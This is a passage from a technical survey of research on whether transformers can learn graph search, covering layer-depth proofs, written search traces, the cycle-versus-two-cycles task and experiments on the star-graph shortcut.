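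Size did help on the memorised grid graphs of Roy and Saparov, but those models could compare coordinates instead of searching a new edge list. (Saparov is also the first author of the December 2024 paper.)

### How much depth a search needs

Ten months earlier, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky had proved in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) that the number of layers needs to grow only with the logarithm of the distance. They compare a transformer to a group of computers that each hold part of the input and exchange messages in rounds. A transformer with $R+1$ layers can run any procedure that takes the group $R$ rounds, as long as each computer has little enough memory. Computer scientists already knew how to find the connected parts of an undirected graph in about $\log D$ rounds, where $D$ is the largest distance between two nodes in the same part, so a transformer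 can do it in about $\log D$ layers.

Conversely, if a transformer of limited width could do much better, the computers could too, and they could then quickly distinguish one large ring of nodes from two rings half its size. Most experts believe telling them apart takes a logarithmic number of rounds, but nobody has proved it. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (2024) extends both results to a family of related tasks, such as detecting cycles.

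Sanford and colleagues also trained models on a task that chains several induction-head look-ups. In the sequence b a e b c a b e b d e a, one look-up from the final a gives b, the letter after the previous a. A second look-up from that b gives c, the letter after the previous b. Their construction needs $\lfloor\log_2 k\rfloor+2$ layers for $k$ look-ups. Trained models followed the same rule. Models with four layers handled up to 4 look-ups, those with five handled up to 8, and those with six handled up to 16. The trained models' attention patterns also resembled the steps of the construction. This is good evidence that training can find a doubling method, but the task has no forks, so it doesn't test how models choose between branches.

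For directed graphs, *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a transformer with $d$ layers can decide reachability on every graph with at most $2^{(d-20)/2}$ nodes. For 41 nodes, the formula gives 31 layers, about five times as many as the model of Kim, He and colleagues has. The theorem covers every possible graph, whereas the trained model was right on nearly all the graphs in its tests. Still, the gap suggests that the formula is of little use for estimating how deep a practical model must be. Ma and Sojoudi also have a construction in which lookahead grows exponentially with depth. They note that it is exact, while large trained models seem to search approximately.

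### Training that leads to the algorithm

None of these proofs shows whether training will find the right weights. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) address this question for undirected graphs in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*. Their models receive a table of which nodes share an edge and predict whether a path connects each pair of nodes.

Ye and colleagues analyse a simplified transformer in which each layer's output is kept separate from its input and attention has no softmax. With $L$ layers, it can solve every graph in which connected nodes are at most $3^L$ edges apart. Distance triples with each layer here because attention can match two nodes whose sets overlap. If each set covers $m$ edges, the nodes can be up to $2m$ apart, and copying the other node's set adds another $m$. This matching would give wrong results with one-way edges, because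 two nodes can lead to the same third node without either leading to the other. They also prove that, if no weight is negative, the model fails on some graph with a distance of $3^L+1$.

In their analysis, the weights consist of two parts. One follows edges, reaching farther with each layer. The other is a shortcut that ignores how nodes are connected and counts their edges, predicting a path between any two nodes that each have many. This is often right on random graphs. If the training data contain many connected pairs more than $3^L$ edges apart, the part that follows edges can't account for them, and training strengthens the shortcut. If the connected pairs are within that distance, training on graphs with several disconnected pieces weakens the shortcut until it disappears.

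An ordinary two-layer transformer behaved as the analysis predicts. After training on random graphs of 20 nodes, it was almost perfect on similar graphs, but it got nearly every graph wrong when the nodes formed two separate chains of ten. The longest distance in those chains is 9, which two layers can handle. When Ye and colleagues removed all training graphs with distances above 9, the model generalised to the chains. Training graphs could also be too easy. One-layer models did best when the training distances went up to their limit of 3.

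The naive generator of Kim, He and colleagues had the opposite fault of producing too few long searches. Paths too long for the models to search can't explain why their eight-layer models failed on larger graphs, because a path in a 49-node graph has at most 48 edges.

The amount of data may be part of the explanation. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small models to answer questions that require two, three or four steps of reasoning in one forward pass. The models needed exponentially more training examples as the number of steps grew. The number of layers they needed grew in proportion to the number of steps, not its logarithm, so not every multi-step task allows doubling, or not every model learns it. Training on easier questions first reduced the amount of data needed, but the growth was still exponential.

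Kim, He and colleagues had suggested that such a curriculum might help models learn to search. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) tests it on language models already trained on ordinary text, raising the lookahead of the training problems in stages without showing written steps. With the same amount of computation, these models did better on 11 reasoning benchmarks than models trained without the curriculum. A model with 1.7 billion parameters gained 14.3 percentage points on one test of multi-step deduction at a lookahead of 48, more than twice the largest lookahead in the 2024 experiments. Because that model was pretrained, its gain doesn't show that a curriculum would work for small models trained from scratch.

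## Written search traces on larger graphs

A model that writes out its search never has to look ahead, so one might expect graph size to matter less to it than to a model that searches inside one forward pass. Kim, He and colleagues tested this in their December 2024 paper and concluded that written steps do not solve the problem of larger graphs. That problem can take four forms:

- A model may be unable to fit its training examples once the graphs reach a certain size.
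- It may fit them but need more and more training as the graphs grow.
- It may fail when a search has to go back further, or run for more steps, than in training, even on graphs of the same size.
- It may fail on graphs larger than any in its training data.

### Predicting the next node of a search

Each example in Kim, He and colleagues' depth-first search task contains an edge list, a start, a goal and the nodes a search has visited so far. The model has to name the next node. For graph A, if the visited nodes are 1, 2, 3, 4, the answer is 5.

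This list leaves out backtracking. A full search trace would run 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1, 5, with one written node for each move back. Without those nodes, the model has to get from 4 back to 1 in a single forward pass and then name an unvisited child of 1. Looking up edges from the last written node isn't enough for this, though the model doesn't need to look ahead to the goal.

The backtrack distance, 3 in this example, measures how far back the search must go. Random graphs rarely require long backtracks, so the researchers wrote a generator that makes every distance equally common:

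1. It draws a graph with the naive generator, which places the nodes in a row with every edge pointing to the right.
2. It sets aside the last $B$ nodes, where $B$ is the backtrack distance, and picks the start and the goal from the others.
3. It adds edges from the start where necessary, so that the start can reach every node to its right.
4. It writes a list of visited nodes that begins with the start and includes all $B$ nodes set aside.

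No edge points left, so none of the $B$ nodes leads to an unvisited node, and the next node is always a child of the start. A model trained only on such examples could learn to name any child of the start that is missing from the list. That rule fails in many real searches, where the nearest unfinished node lies deeper in the graph. So the task tests whether a model can return over a long distance, but it may not test whether the model can work out which node to return to.

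A three-layer model learned the training examples at every graph size the researchers tried. This suggests that larger graphs do not require more layers, whereas a search inside one forward pass needs more layers to cover longer distances. But the task was harder to learn on larger graphs. The researchers trained with 15 random seeds per setting and plotted the lowest loss, so the curves show the best runs rather than typical ones.

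They then kept the maximum graph size at 35 nodes and varied the size of the model. Larger models learned from fewer examples but needed much more computation in total, because each example takes more computation in a larger model. The larger model would be the better choice if training graphs were scarce, but here the supply is unlimited, so computation is the main constraint.

Returns may partly explain why these sequences are hard to learn. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) compares depth-first traces with breadth-first ones, in which the search finishes all the nodes at one distance from the root before going deeper. A four-layer model with about 1.5 million parameters trained on 50,000 traces of each kind, all from trees with 20 nodes. The tree fully determines the correct order in both cases, but the model stayed at low accuracy for substantially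 more passes through the data when it learned depth-first traces.

### Random padding and longer backtracks

In a separate experiment, Kim, He and colleagues trained seven-layer models on 746 million examples to see how well they handled different backtrack distances. The input had 128 positions. The last ones were reserved for the visited nodes, and padding filled whatever space was left before them. With dots for padding, the visited nodes 1, 2 of graph B would appear like this:

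· · · · 1 2

The researchers also tried random padding, which spreads the visited nodes out:

· 1 · · · 2

The program works from right to left, inserting a random number of padding tokens at each node, up to the number still available. Models trained on these padded lists learned to backtrack over greater distances more reliably. The researchers had needed a new graph generator to get a comparable improvement for search inside one forward pass.

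The likely reason is that, when most lists are short, the standard layout gives little training to the weights that read positions far from the end. Random padding puts nodes in those positions even when a list contains only two or three.

Kim, He and colleagues conclude from the size experiments that random padding does not make larger graphs easier to learn. In those experiments, every backtrack distance was already equally common, and larger graphs were still harder. So a lack of long backtracks in the training data can't explain the effect of graph size.

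### Choosing a node, then naming its child

The second task splits each search step into selection and inference. In selection, the model receives the graph and the edges visited so far, and picks a visited node that still has an unvisited child. In inference, it also receives the selected node and has to name one of its unvisited children. Repeating these two parts will eventually reach the goal.

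Suppose a search of graph A has followed the edges 1→2 and 2→3. Node 1 still has the unvisited child 5, and node 3 has the unvisited child 4, so the model can correctly select either node 1 or node 3. If it selects node 1, it must then name 5.

The difficulty depends on two numbers. The frontier size is the number of visited nodes with unvisited children, which is two in the example. The branch count is the number of children of the selected node, which is also two for node 1. The researchers generated graphs so that all combinations of the two numbers were equally common, and tested the models on graphs where both were four.

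Four-layer models again had more trouble as the graphs grew. On graphs of up to 45 nodes, larger models did not learn the task more easily for the same amount of computation. The models did well at selection but poorly at inference on large graphs.

Selecting a node may be easier than naming a child because it has more correct answers. If the frontier has four nodes, any of them will do, while the selected node may have only one unvisited child. One would otherwise expect selection to be harder, because the model has to compare the visited edges with the whole edge list. To name a child, it only has to look up the edges that leave one node and rule out the children it has already visited.

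Neither half depends on the goal, so the trouble with inference arises in a look-up with a few exclusions rather than in looking ahead. That look-up is the operation that is supposed to make written search easy.

### An inability or a rising cost?

In their abstract, Kim, He and colleagues write that searching in written steps "does not resolve this inability to learn to search on larger graphs". This overstates their results on the depth-first task. The three-layer models learned that task at every size tested, though larger graphs required more training. The paper's introduction also describes the task as easier to teach than search without written steps. "Inability" better describes their results on the inference half of the second task.

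Some of the extra training needed for larger graphs might have little to do with search. In the paper's main models, every node name and every position has its own coordinate in the input. If the models for written search use the same encoding, a larger graph adds coordinates, and training has to adjust the weights for each one. Even a model that had found the right procedure for small graphs would then have more to learn.

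The experiments did not test whether the models could continue a search after making a mistake, because the models predicted each step from a correct record of the search so far. Each model was also tested only on graph sizes it was trained for, so the results do not show how the models would perform on larger graphs.

### Telling one cycle from two

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, studied a task in which every node has one incoming and one outgoing edge, so following edges involves no choices. The graph has $2n$ nodes, and the model has to decide whether a path connects two given nodes. In half of the examples, the graph is a single cycle with the two nodes $n$ steps apart. In the other half, it is two cycles of $n$ nodes each, with one of the two given nodes in each cycle.

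With $n=3$ and a question about nodes 1 and 4, the single cycle could be 1→2→3→4→5→6→1, and the two cycles could be 1→2→3→1 and 4→5→6→4. Any two edges in the list are equally likely to share a node in both cases, so two edges give no information about the answer. Three edges can be enough, because 1→2, 2→3 and 3→1 form a loop that the single cycle cannot contain.

Abbe and colleagues generalise this with a quantity they call the globality degree. It is the smallest number $k$ for which some set $S$ of $k$ input tokens satisfies

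$$I\big(X[S],\hat P_X;Y\big)=n^{-O(1)}.$$

Here $X$ is the input, $Y$ is the answer and $\hat P_X$ is a count of how often each token occurs. $I$ is the mutual information, which measures how much information one quantity provides about another. The condition requires that the information the chosen tokens and the counts together provide about the answer shrinks no faster than some inverse power of $n$. For the cycle task, $k$ is at least $n$.

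This matters because gradient descent has to start from something that makes the right answer slightly more likely, and if no small group of tokens does that, it has almost nothing to start from. Predicting the leading node of a star graph with long arms poses much the same problem.

A six-layer model with about 10 million parameters did not learn the task for $n=7$ or more within 100,000 training steps. Each step used 512 new graphs, so at $n=7$ the model saw about 51 million graphs of only 14 nodes each. The amount of training required rose roughly exponentially with $n$, including for models with 25 and 85 million parameters.

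Abbe and colleagues conjecture that transformers can efficiently learn to do better than guessing if and only if the globality degree stays constant as inputs grow. They prove the "only if" part for a task variant with one or three cycles, under simplifying assumptions about the network and its training. In their proof, many ways of swapping node labels leave the input distribution unchanged but produce almost uncorrelated answer rules, so the gradient barely distinguishes the right rule from the others.

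Random graphs also allow a shortcut here, similar to the edge-counting one that Ye and colleagues found. With 24 nodes and 24 edges, the same kind of model reached about 80% accuracy. It had learned to answer "connected" whenever at least one edge left the first node and at least one entered the second, a rule that gives about 82% accuracy by itself. On graphs made of cycles, where the rule is useless, the model's accuracy dropped to 50%.

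The failure also depends on every training graph being equally hard. When Abbe and colleagues mixed all sizes from $n=2$ to $n=7$, the model learned the small ones first and began to improve on $n=7$ within 30,000 steps. Presenting the sizes in order of difficulty brought it to high accuracy slightly sooner. Written steps were still far more efficient than mixing or ordering the sizes. The benefit of mixing is consistent with the success of Kim, He and colleagues' models, which trained on short and long searches together.

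### Which written steps help

Abbe and colleagues prove, under similar assumptions, that a network with room to write intermediate tokens still fails on the cycle variant if training rewards only the final answer and lets the network choose what to write.

Training the model on the right steps works. The model starts at the first of the two nodes and writes each node it passes until it reaches the other node or returns to the start. For the two cycles in the example, it writes 1, 2, 3, 1 and then answers that the nodes are not connected. Each new node depends on only three tokens, namely the current node and the two ends of the edge that leaves it. Even a network that looks only at the first edge in the list has a small chance of finding the next node there, which gives training an initial signal to learn from. The models learned this form of the task easily as $n$ grew.

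On a cycle, the model only has to follow edges and stop at the right point. Abbe and colleagues call this a depth-first search, but a cycle has no dead ends, so the search never has to backtrack.

The generalization test kept the number of nodes at 24 but changed the number of search steps. In training, the search always took 6 steps. The graph was either one cycle with the two nodes 6 apart, or a cycle of 6 and a cycle of 18 with the starting node in the smaller one. In the test, the search took 12 steps, either halfway around a single cycle or all the way around one of two equal cycles. The model quickly reached perfect accuracy on the training problems but failed on the longer ones.

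This is a severe test because the training data contained only one length. The data fit the rules "stop at the other node or on returning to the start" and "stop after six steps" equally well. The model also used learned position vectors, and those for later steps had not been trained on this part of the task.

Abbe and colleagues then changed how the model reads its own output. In what they call an inductive scratchpad, the model produces each state $s[k]$ from the question $Q$ and the previous state alone,

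$$s[k]=g(Q,s[k-1]),$$

where $g$ is the same function at every step. An attention mask hides all earlier states, and the position numbers start again for each new one. In the cycle task, the state is simply the current node. The twelfth step then looks to the network just like the second, and the model did generalize from 6 steps to 12.

It is unclear how well this would carry over to graphs with branches. In graph B, a search that has written 1, 2, 1 must go to 3 next. A model that receives only the last 1 has no record that it already tried 2, and might alternate between 1 and 2 forever. The state would have to include the visited nodes and the route back, so it would grow with the search.

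Since both sets of graphs had 24 nodes, the cycle experiment does not test larger graphs. Abbe and colleagues did test longer inputs in arithmetic. With inductive scratchpads, models trained on the parity of up to 30 bits could handle 50 bits, or 55 with some random seeds. For addition, they generalized from 10 digits to 18 with one input format, and from 4 to 26 with a less natural one. The parity task and the first addition format put random spaces in the input, which trains the model on positions that would otherwise go unused, much as random padding does.

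### Early training on search traces

Two other projects from early 2024 trained models to write whole searches, including failed attempts. *Beyond A∗* (Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) used traces of A∗, a search algorithm that always continues from the position with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated cost to the goal. The tasks were mazes and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. Some models learned to write only the solution, and others learned to write the trace and then the solution.

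The Sokoban score is the share of 200 test puzzles for which at least one of 64 sampled answers was optimal.

| Parameters | Solution only | Trace, then solution | After training on shorter traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 million | 86.8% | 90.8% | 93.7% |
| 175 million | 90.0% | 93.2% | – |
| About 750 million | 92.2% | – | – |

For the last column, the researchers let the smallest trace-writing model produce 32 answers for each training puzzle. They kept the shortest one that ended in an optimal solution, if it was shorter than the original trace, and trained the model further on the result. After three rounds, the model, named Searchformer, wrote traces on average 26.8% shorter than those of A∗.

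As mazes grew, accuracy fell rapidly for the solution-only models but stayed fairly high for the trace-writing ones. The models trained on a deterministic version of A∗ reproduced traces of thousands of tokens without error on more than 90% of test mazes, so long outputs do not inevitably accumulate mistakes. Written search therefore made larger mazes easier to learn, but the test tasks matched the training tasks in size and trace length, so the results do not show that a model trained on small mazes can solve large ones. Longer solutions can also require much more computation, because trace length can grow exponentially with solution length. The researchers had to leave out Sokoban traces of more than 10,000 tokens.

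Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, trained a model with 250 million parameters on Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Its 500,000 training traces came from 12 simple search strategies, and only about 57% of them ended in a solution. The model solved 51.27% of problems with new input numbers, compared with 25.73% for a model trained on 500,000 optimal solutions. After further training that rewarded correct answers, the models solved 36% of the previously unsolved problems. All problems had four input numbers. With five, a trace could reach 60,000 tokens, beyond the model's limit of 4,096.

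### Graphs larger than those in training

A larger graph is harder to search because it can bring new positions and longer traces, and it adds edges that compete for attention. Suppose a look-up gives the matching edge a score of 5 and all others a score of 0. The matching edge then receives 97% of the attention in a list of 6 edges, 83% in a list of 32 and 70% in a list of 64. Training on small graphs does little to widen the gap between the scores beyond what those graphs require.

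Four studies from 2025 and 2026 tested models beyond the sizes or distances in their training data:

- *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) trains transformers from scratch on computation graphs, in which the value of a node depends on the values of other nodes. The models write out the values one node at a time.
- *Less is More* (2025) uses large language models instead of small ones, and trains them on written searches with LoRA, a method that adds a small number of new weights to an existing model.
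- *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) trains transformers by reinforcement learning to follow a chain, rewarding them only for the final answer.
- *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) provides a comparison without written steps. Its model decides whether one node is reachable from another by running the same layers repeatedly.

| Study | In training | In the test | Result |
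|---|---|---|---|
| Abbe and colleagues, all steps visible | 24 nodes, 6 steps | 24 nodes, 12 steps | Fails |
| Abbe and colleagues, last step visible | 24 nodes, 6 steps | 24 nodes, 12 steps | Generalizes |
| *Outcome-Based RL* | Chains of length 12, up to 4 steps | Chains of length 12, up to 11 steps | Generalizes |
| *Thinking Deeper* | Paths of 1 to 5 edges | Paths of up to 12 edges | 100% up to 8 edges, collapse at 10 |
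| *Unlocking* | Up to 32 nodes | More than 32 nodes | Works to about 40 nodes, then declines rapidly |
| *Less is More* | Up to about 100 nodes | Cycles of up to 280 nodes | Still strong at 200 nodes |

The models in the chain experiment learned from rewards for the final answer alone and then handled longer traces. Both results seem to contradict Abbe and colleagues, but the training data included problems of one to four steps. The short problems offer an easy start, and the mix of lengths keeps a model from learning to stop after a fixed number of steps.

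Only the last two rows of the table involve written steps on graphs larger than those in training, and neither settles whether small models can search such graphs. The models in *Unlocking* did better than models trained without written steps, but they extended their range by only about a quarter, and they were evaluating nodes instead of looking for a path. The models in *Less is More* had already been trained on large amounts of text. A cycle also has hardly any forks, so a long trace on one mostly tests whether a model can follow edges.

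*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis of a model that explores a hidden tree by moving through it. After training on trees of depth 1, in which every child of the root is a leaf, the model's success still declines exponentially with tree depth. If training continues on trees of depth 2, the model succeeds on much deeper trees.

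A tree of depth 1 never requires a return to any node but the root. Kim, He and colleagues' generator also lacks returns to intermediate nodes, since its searches always go back to the start. The settings are very different, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to their models, but it suggests that a few small graphs with such returns could improve generalization more than many large graphs without them.

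The number of layers should not prevent small transformers from searching larger graphs. *Chain-of-Thought Shows the Path to a Tree* (2026) constructs a transformer with two layers and two heads that can perform depth-first search on any simple directed graph, in a number of written steps proportional to the nodes plus the edges. Ma and Sojoudi prove that training can produce such a search, though with a fixed first layer and a symmetric set of training examples. The experiments described here do not include a direct test, which would train a small model on full traces, including returns to earlier nodes, from branching graphs of up to 20 nodes, and then have it search graphs of 40 nodes using its own written steps.

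## 2024 to 2025: whether the shortcut is the real cause

By the end of 2024, two groups had trained transformers on star graphs. Bachmann and Nagarajan's networks guessed the leading node, while the network of Kim, He and colleagues almost always got it right. Arvid Frydenlund of the University of Toronto wrote two papers on why the task is hard. In the second, he argues that networks can learn it with the Clever Hans shortcut still in place, as long as training also includes shorter versions of the backward search.

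### Obstacles other than the shortcut

In the 2024 paper, Frydenlund found that the networks were overfitting. With 100 possible node names, the paper's formula gives about $1.4\times10^{18}$ ways to set up a problem with two arms of five nodes. Even two million training graphs will almost never include the same graph with two different goals, so a network can fit the answers through accidental links between node names. Frydenlund therefore added copies of each graph with a different goal. For example, the training data would contain the same edges once with goal 7 and once with goal 4, so only the goal could explain the different answers. On graphs with three to five arms, this stopped decoders (transformers with a causal mask) from overfitting, but they still did not learn the task.

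The position of the question also matters. Bachmann and Nagarajan put the start and goal after the edge list, where the causal mask hides them from every edge. Moving them to the front made no difference when the edges were fully shuffled. When Frydenlund kept each arm's edges together in order and shuffled only the arms, the same move raised the share of successful runs on five-arm graphs from 9% to 100%. However, the second paper points out that this version has a trivial solution. The leading node is always the same distance before the goal in the edge list, so a network can find it by counting positions.

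Frydenlund also proved that a decoder can solve the original task. The proof is a program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer, so a working program shows that suitable weights exist. The decoder's program is complicated because information can only flow to later positions, so it needs one rule for when an arm's next edge comes earlier in the list and another for when it comes later.

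The next table compares model types on fully shuffled edges, with one extra goal per graph. It shows the percentage of 11 runs that learned the task.

| Model | 2 arms | 3 arms | 4 arms | 5 arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Encoder for the prompt, decoder for the answer | 9 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate encoders for prompt and answer | 64 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| One encoder for both | 100 | 45 | 18 | 9 |
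| One encoder for both, larger model | 100 | 100 | 91 | 100 |

An encoder has no causal mask. The models in the last three rows learned to fill in answers with some nodes hidden, which makes the shortcut less useful. The second model is more informative despite its few successes, because it learned by ordinary teacher forcing with the shortcut available. It is unclear why a single encoder does so much better than two, but Frydenlund suggests that the single encoder may write the goal into the last answer position and use it from there while processing the graph.

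### How extra information makes the answers less useful

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, agrees with Bachmann and Nagarajan that the shortcut removes the training signal from the later nodes, but disputes that the shortcut must be blocked to replace that signal.

Frydenlund uses "supervision" to include a network's inputs as well as the correct answers it has to predict, since whoever designs the task chooses both. The term usually covers only the answers. If the network receives the 5 in graph A, the next answer, 6, teaches it only edge look-up, but if the 5 is hidden, the same answer teaches it something about searching back from the goal. Frydenlund calls the problem "adulteration", meaning that extra correct information makes the answers less useful for learning the intended task.

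Suppose training hides every node after the start. The goal is 7, and the network has to predict 5, 6 and 7 without seeing any of them in its own output:

| Node to predict | What the network has to do | Steps back from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Copy the goal from the question | 0 |
| 6 | Find the edge 6→7 and read its source | 1 |
| 5 | Find 6→7, then 5→6, and read the source of the second edge | 2 |

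Predicting 6 takes the same step as the first half of the search for 5. A network that has learned only this step predicts 6 correctly, which lowers its loss, and it can then learn to repeat the step to find 5. Frydenlund calls this task decomposition.

Hiding only some nodes gives a network less exact practice at searching backward from the goal. On a longer arm, a network that sees the leading node but not the second can find the third by following two edges forward, without using the goal. Frydenlund leaves open how much this forward search helps a network learn the backward search.

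### Six changes to the task

Frydenlund tested the idea on small decoders with eight layers, two attention heads and vectors of 64 numbers. Each run used up to 100 million freshly generated graphs, so the network could not memorise a fixed training set. The graphs had two to five arms of equal length and only as many node names as nodes, and the question came before the graph. Frydenlund ran most settings five times with different random seeds. A run succeeded if the network wrote more than 95% of the paths correctly.

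Without further changes, all 40 runs failed, even though the smallest graphs had only nine nodes. In 39 of the runs, the network learned the shortcut perfectly and guessed the leading node. Frydenlund then tried several changes, mostly one at a time.

**Hiding or replacing earlier nodes.** During training, this method replaces some of the correct earlier nodes with blanks or random nodes. A random node also teaches the network not to rely on edge look-up. For example, if a 3 replaces the 5 in graph A, edge look-up gives 4 instead of 6. Unlike teacherless training, this method hides only part of the path and lets the network read its own output when generating an answer.

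**Ordering the edges.** The edges of each arm appear in order from the start outwards, but mixed with those of other arms. Graph A could be 1→2, 1→5, 5→6, 2→3, 6→7, 3→4. The position of 5→6 can then read that 5 is a leading node, and the position of 6→7 can pick this up from 5→6. In a shuffled list, 6→7 may come first, and the causal mask prevents it from reading 5→6. (The position after the list can still read every edge.)

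**Ranking future nodes.** An additional loss trains the network to score the remaining nodes of the path in the order in which they occur:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=i}^{M}\sum_{k=j+1}^{M}\max\big(0,\,1-(\sigma_i[j]-\sigma_i[k])\big)$$

Here $\sigma_i[j]$ is the score the network gives the path's $j$-th node at step $i$. After the start of graph A, node 5 should score at least one point more than 6, and 6 at least one more than 7. If 5 scores 3 and 6 scores 2.4, this pair adds 0.4 to the loss. A second term, which early experiments showed to be crucial, ranks all three above 2, 3 and 4. The network can place 6 above 3 by looking only one step back from the goal, so the loss again rewards part of the search. Frydenlund applies this loss to the second-to-last layer and adds a ninth layer to compensate.

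**Training on trees.** Most training graphs have arms that fork, while the test graphs are ordinary star graphs. Suppose an arm has the edges 1→5, 5→8, 5→6 and 6→7, with goal 7. The network must write every node in the arm and end with the goal, so the answer is 1, 5, 8, 6, 7. No edge leads from 8 to 6, so the look-up fails there. At node 5, the network has to identify 6 as the branch that leads to the goal and write it after 8, which is a smaller version of the choice at the start. The answer resembles a depth-first search that leaves out the steps back, except that the network must look ahead to leave the right branch until last.

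One method changes the goal in training, so that it can be any node after the start on the correct arm. If the goal in graph A is 6, the network finds 5 by going back one step instead of two. In the test, the goal is always the end of an arm.

**Mixing arm lengths.** The training graphs range from arms of two nodes up to a maximum, so short searches appear alongside long ones.

### Success rates

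The table gives the percentage of successful runs. Each cell lists the results for two, three, four and five arms, and a dash means that Frydenlund did not run that setting. For mixed lengths, the columns show the maximum length, and the tests also mix lengths.

| Change | Arms of 5 nodes | 7 nodes | 9 nodes | 12 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | – | – |
| Hiding stretches of the path | 100, 100, 100, 60 | 80, 40, 20, 40 | 40, 0, 0, 0 | 0, –, –, – |
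| Ordering the edges | 100, 100, 100, 60 | 100, 60, 0, 0 | 40, 0, –, – | 0, 0, –, – |
| Ranking future nodes | 100, 100, 100, 80 | 100, 100, 80, 60 | 100, 100, 100, 60 | 100, 100, 60, 0 |
| Training on trees | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 60, 100, 20, 60 | 80, 0, 0, 0 | 0 in every run |
| Changing the goal | 100, 100, 80, 40 | 100, 80, 20, 40 | – | – |
| Mixing arm lengths | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 60, 20, 0, 0 | 40, 20, 0, 0 | 0, –, –, – |

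Every change made the smallest graphs learnable, but most of the changes became unreliable at seven nodes per arm. Replacing some nodes as well as hiding others gave no consistent advantage. It helped on graphs with three arms of nine nodes, where 80% of runs succeeded, but no runs succeeded with four or five arms of seven nodes. Varying the number of arms without varying their length did not help.

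Ranking gave the best results. It worked in every run on graphs with two or three arms of 12 nodes. Finding the leading node on these graphs takes ten steps back from the goal, so the nine-layer networks must have covered more than one edge in some layers. With arms of 15 nodes, 60% of runs succeeded on two-arm graphs and none did on three-arm graphs. Simpler ways of favouring future nodes did worse, including one that preferred the same order but gave distant nodes very small weights in the loss. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) uses a similar ranking objective. On graphs with five arms of length five, only its ranking model reached perfect accuracy, and models with up to four output heads for future tokens failed.

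Some of the failed runs might have succeeded with more training. On graphs with five arms of 12 nodes, no run with ranking reached 95%, but all of them did clearly better than guessing. Hiding stretches of the path did no better than chance on graphs with three to five arms of nine nodes. When Frydenlund combined hiding with ordered edges, 60% of runs succeeded on the five-arm graphs. This suggests that the causal mask and the lack of practice are separate problems.

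The training data also affected the results. When Frydenlund changed the goal but went back to a fixed training set, 100 node names and a question placed after the graph, only 3 of 20 runs succeeded, compared with 16 of 20 in the new setting. Hu and colleagues had earlier found that changing the goal did not work in the original setting. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) also reports lower scores for two existing methods on a fixed set of 200,000 graphs than the methods' developers had obtained with fresh graphs.

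### Naming the end of a known arm

Another experiment separates choosing an arm from tracing it. Before writing the path, the network had to write each arm's first and last nodes as a pair. For graph A, it could write 2, 4, 5, 7 and then the path 1, 5, 6, 7. After writing 2, it only has to find the end of that arm.

Only 4 of 80 runs succeeded, all on graphs with two arms. In the four-arm runs that Frydenlund examined in detail, the networks wrote the leading nodes correctly and in the required order, but matched the first one to the correct end only a quarter of the time. Frydenlund concludes that the main difficulty is reconstructing an arm, not planning. The same kind of network can follow an arm to its end if it writes each node, because each step is then a single look-up. It fails when it has to take several steps at once and has not been trained on fewer.

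Writing extra nodes is therefore not enough by itself. Frydenlund also had networks list the nodes of the correct arm in any order before writing the path. Listing them in reverse would have required only one look-up per node, but the networks did not learn to do this. They learned the task on five-node arms but failed in every run on graphs with four or five arms of nine nodes.

### How much of the original claim survives

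These results refute the claim that next-token training on correct paths can't teach a decoder to choose the leading node. They also show that blocking the shortcut isn't necessary. Ordering the edges, changing the goal and mixing lengths all leave the shortcut in place and keep the ordinary loss, whereas ranking adds a different objective. But all of these methods change the training examples, and Bachmann and Nagarajan's claim was about graphs that all have the same shape, with the goal at the end of an arm. Frydenlund's networks also failed on such graphs, even with unlimited fresh data.

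That failure may depend on what the loss covers. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* reports that decoders can learn the task from fresh graphs when they also have to predict the prompt's tokens, while training on the path alone took far more examples. Every inner node of an arm appears in two edges, so predicting the second appearance may teach a network to connect edges. This repetition also means the edges are not completely random, although Frydenlund had dismissed predicting the graph on the grounds that they are. Even when decoders predicted the prompt, the number of examples needed grew exponentially with graph size.

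Frydenlund's claim that decomposition is necessary seems too strong. Networks learn the small graphs when the edges are in order, even though the arms are still all the same length, the goal is at the end and no nodes are hidden. Decomposition isn't always enough either. Trees whose nodes can have up to four children also contain smaller searches, but no run trained on them succeeded on star graphs with four or five arms. Frydenlund attributes this to training targets that gave several children equal probability, which is the guess the network needs to unlearn. Frydenlund does not explain why a network needs smaller searches. There is little support for the earlier idea that the task is hard because the whole answer depends on one token, the goal, since naming several nodes of the arm in the question worked no better than naming one at random.

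The two sides also disagree about more realistic tasks. Frydenlund considers the conjecture about story writing unfounded, or at least very limited, because small changes can make the star graph learnable. Real tasks usually contain both easier and harder cases, so they may provide the practice that star graphs lack. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, models trained with ordinary next-token prediction begin to learn planning on binary trees, where looking up edges leaves choices open. However, neither Frydenlund nor Bachmann and Nagarajan tested stories.

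### Why Kim, He and colleagues succeeded

The models of Kim, He and colleagues could not use the shortcut, but that can't explain their success, because Bachmann and Nagarajan's network failed even when it had to predict only the leading node, which also rules out the shortcut. Frydenlund attributes the models' success to the varied arm lengths and lookaheads in the training graphs, which let them learn short searches before long ones.

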